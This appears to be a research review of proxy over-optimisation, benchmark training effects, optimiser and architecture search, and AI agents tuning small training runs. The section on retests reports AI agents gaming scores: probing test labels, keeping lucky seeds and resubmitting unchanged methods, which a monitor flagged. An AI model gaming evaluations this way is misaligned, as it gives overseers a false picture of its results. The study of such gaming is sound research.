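| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Beyond 147 answers, raising the proxy score further lowers the true score, which is called over-optimisation. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives about the same true score as choosing from six. But the decline is slow, because the distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. A developer who chose from seven times as many answers as the optimal 147 would lose only 0.04 in true score.

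Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and results for single questions are much more erratic. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. A reward model of 12 million parameters picked "a sponge" from 10 answers, an answer about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model rated the pothole answer slightly above the sponge, so it is evidently imperfect too.

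Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same change in score, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have already altered. Distance is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When gold scores were plotted against proxy scores, the methods looked fairly similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. In these experiments, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

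Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. In the example above, halving b to 0.1 doubles the peak gold score to 1.6 and raises the number of answers needed to reach it from 147 to 24 million. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

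Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, though they didn't test for each variant separately. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would learn to favour length, and optimisation would push answers past the point where length helps. Regressional Goodhart with bell-curve errors can't explain the decline, because the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score.

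### How much optimisation a proxy can take

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the largest gain that optimisation can achieve. They treat the true quality of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

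gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons available for training the reward model, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. A developer can therefore at best find the best of those 2pM, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm.

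Adding data therefore helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they took the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation reached. For the smallest reward model, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation and plain ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which rule is right. The square-root rule fit significantly better for the two larger reward models when the labels had no noise. None of these tests used human preferences. They all selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so it isn't certain that the rule holds when training changes the model.

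Other recent experiments do train the model, and show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. A cheap AI judge scored every answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to questions from a different test. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31% around step 240 and fell to 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

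The stronger judge is also a model and has its own biases. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias would shift a whole curve up or down, but could not make one judge's curve fall while the other's rises. They can't fully exclude a bias that changed as the answers changed, which could make the curves diverge in this way.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. This reduced the fall on the science questions to 16 to 18 points and hardly affected the peak. Stopping near the peak would have preserved more, but a developer needs the expensive judge to find it.

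Testing a proxy on ordinary examples doesn't show how well it will track the target under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to pick the better of two stories, using labels from a larger gold judge. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the immediate judges produced better story-writing models, as rated by the gold judge. When judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the immediate judge reached a rating of 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501.

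Reasoning may not explain this result, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, among the reasoning judges, training with an earlier, less accurate version sometimes produced a better writer than training with the final one. This suggests that accuracy on fixed examples is a poor way to choose a judge for training.

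### Why the proxy and the target part ways

As an imperfect proxy is optimised, the true score can rise and then fall, but it can also keep improving, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when optimising a proxy reward makes the target reward fall. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each behaviour is then a point, and all the possible behaviours together form a solid with flat sides. A reward function is an arrow, and the reward grows steadily as the point moves in the arrow's direction. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the target's measures how much the two rewards disagree.

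Suppose a developer has six units of effort. Each point of general usefulness takes two units, and each point of quiz technique takes one. The target is usefulness alone, while the proxy is the sum of usefulness and technique.

| Stage | Usefulness (the target) | Quiz technique | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The effort runs out | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Trading usefulness for technique | 1 | 4 | 5 |
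| End | 0 | 6 | 6 |

While there is effort to spare, the developer raises the proxy fastest by increasing both qualities equally, which also raises the target. Once all six units of effort are in use, the developer can raise the proxy only by giving up a point of usefulness for two points of technique. As the developer keeps making this trade, the proxy rises from 4 to 6 and the target falls back to zero. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the target's stays at 45° throughout, and the target starts to fall when the search reaches the limit of what six units can achieve.

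Near such an edge, the proxy also rises more slowly for each unit of distance the point moves. Karwowski and colleagues use this as a warning. If the angle between the proxy and the target is at most θ, they show that one should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin θ × the length of the proxy's arrow

In the example, the proxy's arrow has a length of √2, so the threshold is sin 45° × √2 = 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to (2, 2) and 0.45 after that, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the search at (2, 2), where usefulness is 2.

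The rule is cautious because it has to prevent a fall for every possible target within the angle θ of the proxy. If the target had been quiz technique, which is also 45° from the proxy, stopping at (2, 2) would have left it at 2 when it could have reached 6. The experiments used about 30,000 combinations of small artificial worlds, rewards and settings, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It also fails if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed. The 19.3% depends on how Karwowski and colleagues built their worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong.

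### Training for the test

A benchmark is a proxy for the abilities that people want from a model, and developers can raise the score by training on the kind of task it contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating because the test questions stay out of the training data. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice exercises to the pretraining text. They also include choosing a data mixture because it gives good benchmark results in trial runs, and cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Any developer who picks datasets by small models' benchmark scores is therefore training on the test task by their definition.

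Researchers compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, or about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this, the gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

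Most developers keep their pretraining data secret, so this doesn't prove that the newer models had trained more on such questions, but two further experiments support that explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models recreated gaps of about the same size. The second changed the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage under the usual method, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the answers were listed as lettered choices. Removing the letters from MMLU cut their lead there to less than a point. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

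Unlike in the reward-model experiments, the target doesn't seem to get worse here, since newer models don't appear to know less than older ones. But their scores have risen in a way that adds little to their knowledge, which is causal Goodhart. A curve of score against compute fitted to older models will underestimate the scores of newer ones.

Practice also changes the shape of that curve. The researchers fitted accuracy with

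accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c)

where r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to climb, and α is the slope. For the older models, MMLU scores began to climb at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions they began to climb at 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less compute. A straight line in log C, with no flat part, explained 63% of the variation in scores before the practice and 95% after it.

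The jump in MMLU scores, which is part of the dispute over emergent abilities, remained under a continuous measure, as Du's team had also found. But fine-tuning all the models on the same task data made progress visible in much smaller ones. A developer comparing small models can likewise fine-tune each one briefly before testing, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. The resulting forecast applies to a large model fine-tuned the same way, which is often what a developer wants, since few people use a model straight after pretraining.

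### From reward models to small training runs

A small model that stands in for a large one has much in common with a reward model. In both cases, the developer checks the stand-in on ordinary options, then uses it to search among others, and seldom measures the target. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were also smaller models standing in for a larger one, though they imitated its preferences rather than predicting how a training run would turn out.

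Reward models and small training runs make errors for different reasons. A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and its scores for unfamiliar text can be badly wrong, as with the tornado. A small training run tests each dataset by training a model on it, so text that looks good to a judge improves the result only if the small model learns something useful from it. The run's errors come mostly from its size, as when a strict data filter suits only a short run. These errors may be more regular than a reward model's, and a few runs of intermediate size could reveal them, but a search would still favour whatever suits small models best.

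The amount of optimisation also differs. Generating 60,000 answers is easy, but 60,000 training runs are expensive even for small models. By the best-of-n formula, choosing from 25 options gives a distance of 1.5, and choosing from 1,000 gives 2.4. With the invented coefficients above, choosing from 25 would stop short of the peak, and choosing from 1,000 would go slightly past it. But a and b could be very different for small training runs, and the reward-model experiments don't indicate their values. A developer can also move much farther, as reinforcement learning does, by repeatedly modifying the winner instead of choosing once from a fixed list.

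Checking the proxy again during the search should help in both settings. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if a developer retrained the reward model at regular intervals on fresh comparisons. If the coefficients stayed the same and the distances simply added up, k rounds would raise the final gold score by

b × d × ln k

so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. This counteracts only the decline that b describes, and leaves the ordinary selection error as it was. They didn't test the calculation in training.

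For small training runs, the equivalent is to take some of the candidates the search has found most recently and train them at a larger size. Older candidates won't do, because *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a proxy can still agree with expert judgement on old cases after it has stopped agreeing on the outputs a developer is now optimising. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule would need the same data, because a developer can't bound the disagreement between small and large models without training some large ones.

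The studies of reward models plot the true score against the amount of optimisation. A developer searching with small models would want the same curve for training runs. The selection experiment by Khaddaj's team is close to this, as it found that the benefit of selected data shrank as the proxy model got smaller, but it varied the size of the proxy rather than the strength of the search.

Measuring the curve directly looks feasible at modest scale. A team could train 10,000 models of 4 million parameters, each on a different dataset, and draw random groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of them. It would then train a billion-parameter model on the dataset that scored best in each group. Ten groups of each size would take 40 large runs, compared with the 75 of that size in *DataDecide*. Lourie and colleagues put the training time for a model of 4 million parameters at under an hour on one graphics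 processor, so the small runs would take less than 10,000 processor-hours, a small fraction of the 820,000 that *DataDecide* used.

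## Automated search on small models

In much automated research on training recipes, a program or an AI agent now repeatedly proposes a change to a recipe, trains a small model with it, and keeps the change if the score improves. The developer then uses the winning recipe for a large model. This search heavily optimises the small model's score, which is a proxy for the large model's performance, and the improvement also has to hold when training uses far more compute.

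Such a search can overfit to the proxy task, meaning that further searching keeps improving the small model's score but makes the recipe worse for larger models. Held-out text can reveal ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text during a single run, but not this kind, because the search already uses that text to score every small model. For example, a search might settle on a learning rate that falls very quickly, which suits a 20-minute run. The small model would predict new text well, and the problem would appear only when someone used the same schedule for a week-long run.

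After enough trials, a search can also overfit to the held-out text. Testing on fresh text reveals this, but detecting overfitting to the proxy task requires testing on a larger model.

### The search that produced Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem meta-overfitting. The team, mostly at Google, searched for a better optimiser than AdamW. Each candidate was a short program, built from 45 mathematical functions, that takes the gradient and returns an adjustment to the model's parameters. Good programs are very rare among the possible ones. The best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW on a test that needed little compute.

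The team therefore started from AdamW and evolved a population of 1,000 programs. At each step, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and added, deleted or changed one statement in the copy. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population.

Each test trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU V2 chips. A search on 100 chips took about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. It tested only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because the software recognised most of the rest as equivalent to programs it had already tested. Repeats and restarts brought the total to about 3,000 chip-days, enough for roughly 216,000 tests of 20 minutes.

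The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy tasks, and some took days on 512 newer chips. To detect overfitting, the team tested programs on an intermediate task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one search, results on the intermediate task began to decline about 15% of the way through. In another, they kept improving until about 90%, and that search found a better program. Half of 50 searches overfitted early, and those that overfitted later tended to find programs that transferred better. Proxy scores kept improving in both groups, so they could not be used to detect overfitting.

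The team then chose among the promising programs in stages. In their example, a program that does well on proxy task A moves to task B, which is ten times larger, and only programs that beat the existing optimiser on B move to task C, which is a hundred times larger than A. This removes many programs that suit only tiny tasks. But a target 10,000 times larger than A is a hundred times larger than C, so predicting performance on the target still requires extrapolating from C.

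Finally, they simplified the winner. About 70% of the statements in an evolved program had no effect on its output, and software removed those automatically. The researchers then deleted steps that made no measurable difference, such as an arcsine, and rewrote the rest. One part divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of taking its sign. The result was Lion:

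update = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

Here g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients, updated to 0.99m + 0.01g after each step. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves the same distance, up or down.

Chen and colleagues simplified partly because they expected simpler programs to transfer better, an intuition they did not measure. One further simplification, using the same average for the update and for m, lowered a small image classifier's accuracy from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%.

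### How Lion did on larger models

Lion's advantage held up well in pretraining on a large image collection, where it matched AdamW's accuracy with a third to a fifth of the compute. In language models of 110 million to 731 million parameters, it was up to twice as fast as AdamW on small datasets. But in models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens from a much larger collection, Chen and colleagues found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that uses less memory. Lion's average benchmark scores were slightly higher, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that optimisers differ less on large, high-quality datasets.

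Semenov and colleagues (2025) also found that Lion's rank depends heavily on batch size. In their 124-million-parameter models, it did badly with batches of 16,000 tokens. This is because small batches give noisy gradients, and taking the sign turns a tiny error around zero into a full step in the wrong direction. Lion improved greatly at 131,000 tokens, and at 262,000 it was close behind the two leaders, AdEMAMix and MARS. This pattern favours Lion in large training runs, which use large batches, but a search that had tested language models only with small batches would probably have rejected it.

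The search also couldn't find more advanced methods such as Shampoo because, as Chen and colleagues note, it lacked the functions needed to build them. Shampoo is one of the matrix-based optimisers that later did well against AdamW.

### Scores that need little or no training

Some proxies used in architecture search, which looks for the best arrangement of a network's layers and connections, take much less computation than a 20-minute training run. In *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2021), Mohamed Abdelfattah and colleagues scored networks before any training, using a single batch of data. One type of score measures how sensitive the network's loss is to each of its starting weights. On a standard collection of 15,625 small image networks, their best score had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with accuracy after training, compared with 0.61 for a rival method that trained each network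 in a reduced form. These correlations correspond to ranking about 81% and 72% of pairs of networks in the right order.

Colin White and colleagues then compared such scores with much simpler ones in *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022). They found that counting a network's parameters, or the operations it needs to process an image, was surprisingly competitive. So a score may correlate well with accuracy across random architectures mainly because it reflects size, and larger networks in the collection tend to be more accurate. A search that maximises such a score will move towards the largest network it is allowed to build. If the developer fixes the size, the part of the score that reflects size no longer helps to choose between candidates.

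An example from engineering shows how a quickly computed score can fail once it guides a search. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), optimisers and AI agents designed aircraft wings. A learned model estimates a wing's performance in about a second, while the full simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. The learned model was trained only on simulations that ran successfully, and it often predicted excellent performance for wings on which the simulation failed. Of 6,629 requested simulations, 4,009 returned no score.

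They also trained classifiers to predict these failures. For existing designs, the classifiers gave a wing whose simulation failed a higher risk than one whose simulation worked 65% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For wings proposed by the optimisers, the range was 41% to 75%. A failed simulation uses up a test without giving the developer a score, though it doesn't prove that the wing is bad.

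### AI agents that tune small training runs

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a program called autoresearch. In it, an AI agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the result improves (Karpathy, 2026). The agent can read its earlier results and form a hypothesis about what to try next, which the evolutionary search for Lion could not do.

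*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that an agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applying all 20 to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. The details are in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a log of attempts to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in as little training time as possible. A private version of autoresearch worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then trained a 24-layer model with the changes. Training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on the same eight processors.

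The compute gap was moderate: the larger run took roughly 35 times as much compute as the small runs, if those had nanochat's default length. The 12-layer version has 110 million parameters that count for scaling, according to *d12_optimized_286m_seed1*, the information page for a model of the same design. The 24-layer version has about 730 million by the same arithmetic.

The gain is unlikely to be luck. Before the changes, seven identical runs of the larger model scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on CORE, an average over 22 tests, with a mean of 0.257. Only four beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565. Five runs with the changes averaged 0.269, although they were shorter. The difference is about four times its standard error. CORE is also separate from the validation loss that autoresearch normally uses to accept changes, so the agent had not simply tuned the recipe to one piece of text. Validation loss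 improved much less, from 0.71854 to 0.71808, so Karpathy didn't shorten the run further.

The log records only the combined effect of the 20 changes, so some may do nothing in the larger model, or even harm it slightly. This could happen because the best value of a setting can change with model size, as it did for batch size. Karpathy had originally tuned batch size on the 12-layer model, at about half a million tokens. A 26-layer model did better with a million, so he replaced the fixed value with a rule that calculates batch size from depth.

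An agent working under a five-minute limit has a reason to use smaller batches, because they allow more adjustments in that time. The blog Garry's List reproduces the results of one session in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes, the first of which halved the batch from 524,000 tokens to 262,000. This improved the five-minute run, but copying the setting to a large model would be a mistake.

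Karpathy reported that a second round, in which he told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, cut the time to 1.65 hours. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Two of the changes that helped, a "smear" gate and a "backout" connection, were already in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of the contest. It warns that not every improvement will carry over to larger scales. In this round the agent was mostly adapting ideas that people had found on other small models. Such ideas can still carry over to much larger models, as the Muon optimiser from the same contest did.

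### Retests on production models

Karpathy's larger model was still tiny by commercial standards. When Anthropic retested an agent's discovery on one of its own products, the improvement did not carry over.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from alignment research: how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The score is

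(method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model gets 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels, a method that reaches 65% scores 0.25. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic has not published Sonnet 4's size, so the compute gap is unknown. The method uses the strong model's initial preference between two answers to correct labels, but on the production data that preference was too weak to correct many. The researchers suspect they did not draw out the model's preferences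 well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking. The data changed along with the model, so the failure can't be attributed to scale alone. At the small scale, the researchers also moved two methods from chat data to mathematics and code. One worked on both, and the other failed on code.

Some of the original gains were suspect because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Another trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which reveals the correct label. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as strict as around ten in hundreds of hours.

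A later project had more success over a smaller difference in model size. Anthropic (2026) had agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. For deception, an agent made more than 150 attempts on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and closed 82% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. Anthropic found that the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents mostly refined techniques from published research, which may be one reason the results transferred. On flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 agent runs, and Anthropic excluded those runs. In some of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

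In one test, the project skipped small models and had Claude Sonnet 5 experiment directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This was practical because the winning method needed only about 2,000 training examples, whereas pretraining methods can't be tested with so few. The benchmarks were still proxies for good behaviour, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

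### Successive halving

Karpathy expects the large AI companies to have many agents tune small models and then, as he wrote in a post on X that Kahn quotes, "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Chen's team did the same with tasks A, B and C. The standard version of this staged selection is successive halving, which Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar applied to hyperparameter tuning in 2016. It goes as follows:

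1. Give every option the same small budget and rank the results.
2. Keep the best half, or another fixed share, and discard the rest.
3. Give each survivor a larger budget, so that the whole round costs about as much as the one before.
4. Repeat until one option is left.

Suppose a developer starts with 64 recipes, keeps a quarter of them after each round and quadruples the compute per recipe. The developer trains 64 recipes at 1 unit of compute each, then 16 at 4 units, 4 at 16 units and 1 at 64 units. Each round uses 64 units and the whole search uses 256, while training all 64 recipes at the largest size would use 4,096.

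Staged selection corrects some of the errors of a single round. If each round trains new models with new seeds, a recipe that won by luck has to be lucky again, and one that suits only the smallest models will tend to drop out as the budget grows. However, the procedure never returns to a discarded recipe. Suppose 63 of the recipes have a removable loss within 1% of C^−0.05, where C is compute, and the last one follows 1.04 × C^−0.065. That recipe starts about 4% worse than the others but improves faster.

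| Compute per recipe | Recipes still in the search | Loss of the 63 ordinary recipes | Loss of the slow starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.990 to 1.010 | 1.040 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.924 to 0.942 | 0.950 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.862 to 0.879 | 0.868 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.804 to 0.820 | 0.794 |

The slow starter is the best of all 64 recipes at 64 units, but the search drops it in the first round because it comes last. More precise measurement wouldn't prevent this, since the slow starter is the worst recipe at the first round's size. Methods that depend on an ability small models lack have the same problem. In the weak-to-strong experiments, Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but they think these approaches might work on more capable ones.

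One response is to vary the starting budget. Hyperband, which Lisha Li, Jamieson, Talwalkar and colleagues developed, runs successive halving several times, with starting points ranging from many options on tiny budgets to a few options on large ones. An option that starts slowly may then enter the search with a budget large enough for it to do well, but the runs with large starting budgets test fewer options.

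Another approach is to use the results of full-scale tests to change what the search proposes next. In the wing-design experiments, Yang and colleagues found that feedback from full simulations helped standard optimisers produce working designs when it changed their later proposals. In one version, the feedback was used only to choose from a fixed list of designs already selected by a low-compute score, much like a final filter.

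A developer could also rank recipes by how fast they improve. In the example, the slow starter's loss falls by 8.6% between 1 and 4 units, while the others' losses fall by about 6.7%. But measuring this for every recipe means training all 64 at 4 units, which alone uses 256 units, as much as the entire staged search.

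## Whether small experiments can sustain AI research

A search that starts with small models can discard a recipe that would have been best at full size. If the most valuable ideas look unpromising in small models, researchers need large runs to find them, and the supply of compute limits how fast they progress. This matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the software that trains their successors, the successors do the same job faster, and progress accelerates without new hardware.

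Sceptics expect a shortage of compute to prevent this. Their argument has four premises:

1. The largest algorithmic gains grow with scale.
2. Researchers cannot recognise such gains in small experiments.
3. Progress therefore needs runs near frontier size.
4. Extra research labour, human or AI, cannot replace those runs.

If all four are true, compute would hold back even a fully automated research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no such bottleneck appeared and research kept producing progress as it has in three subfields of AI. They call the evidence on whether compute would be a bottleneck mixed, because it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs.

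### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) treats the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a function of compute, though people usually quote it as a single number. If the old method needs C operations to reach some loss and the new one needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss, the gain is f(C).

They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The removable parts of the loss followed

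transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

If an LSTM needs compute C to reach a given loss, the transformer's calculated efficiency gain at that loss grows as C^0.28. Its advantage therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

Most other changes gave a nearly constant gain across scales. When the researchers removed four later improvements from a modern transformer, its scaling exponent only fell from 0.093 to 0.089. Together, the four improvements gave a gain of 1.33, less than the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separately measured gains.

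The other gain that grew with scale came from switching from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between parameters and text to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's published formula instead of training models. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.0 (no improvement) at 10¹⁹ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and about 7 at 10²³.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that all the changes they considered add up to a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. The switch to transformers and the new division of compute account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

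The total depends on a very long extrapolation. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million, so the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than that of any run. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, a 25% change in the difference between the two exponents lowers the total from 3,360 to 485 or raises it to 35,860. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both architectures, but few people have studied how to scale LSTMs.

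The study also tested only six innovations, and the forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the field has produced more than 40. Some of the untested ones may strengthen the study's case, though. Gundlach's team assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies, one of which puts the gain at 7 at 10²² operations and the other at 20 at 10²⁰. They disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

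Better data may be the main exception. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They estimate that better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that the data gains matter less for larger models, because these have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

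The claim that the largest gains grow with scale looks right for architecture and for the division of compute, but is unproven for data. A larger comparison of LSTMs and transformers would test the claim about architecture directly. The fitted curves imply a gain of roughly 50 for an LSTM run of 10¹⁹ operations and roughly 200 for one of 10²¹. The larger run would take less than twice the compute of the largest models in *DataDecide*. If both architectures were carefully tuned and the gain still levelled off well below 200, that would undermine the extrapolation to 2023.

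### Small gains and unpredictable gains

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, argues that researchers often can't foresee gains that grow with scale. Josephson's team divided past advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which offer little benefit or even do harm until models are large. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of 3.5. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances such as the transformer give gains of 10 to 50 or more at large scale and may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain.

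The team classified most of these advances from published accounts. The only compute-dependent one it tested was multi-query attention, which did not lower the small model's loss for a given amount of compute. But people use multi-query attention to save memory when a model generates text, and the experiment did not measure memory use.

The saving is easy to calculate without training anything. For every earlier token, a transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in each of several parallel attention heads. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set. Take a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, reading 8,000 tokens at two bytes per number. Ordinary attention needs

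2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 8,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 21 gigabytes

and multi-query attention needs a sixty-fourth of that, about 0.3 gigabytes. A developer would still have to check that sharing doesn't make the model worse, but nobody needed a large run to discover that the memory saving grows with the number of heads.

The history of Josephson's other examples also counts against the premise. Researchers first demonstrated the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of about 10¹⁹ operations, around a fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4, though larger experiments probably contributed to the versions in today's models.

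The first transformer experiments, in 2017, used at least as much compute as a typical notable model of the time, although the largest runs used far more. Gundlach's team assumes that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which puts the typical budget for 2017 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. We can't tell from this history whether researchers need a certain absolute amount of compute, which gets cheaper every year, or a certain fraction of the compute used at the frontier, which does not get cheaper. These three advances were also unusually large, and large advances are easier to spot early than small ones.

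A gain can be small in small models and still be predictable. Suppose a method has a gain of 1.05 at 10¹⁸ operations, 1.26 at 10¹⁹ and 1.51 at 10²⁰. The gain rises by a factor of 1.2 with each tenfold increase in compute, so if that trend continued, it would reach 4.5 at 10²⁶. Even if the true factor were 1.15, the gain would be 3.2, and the developer would still want the method. The only methods that developers could not recognise from small runs are those that give no gain at small sizes but a large one at much greater compute, such as 4.5 at 10²⁶.

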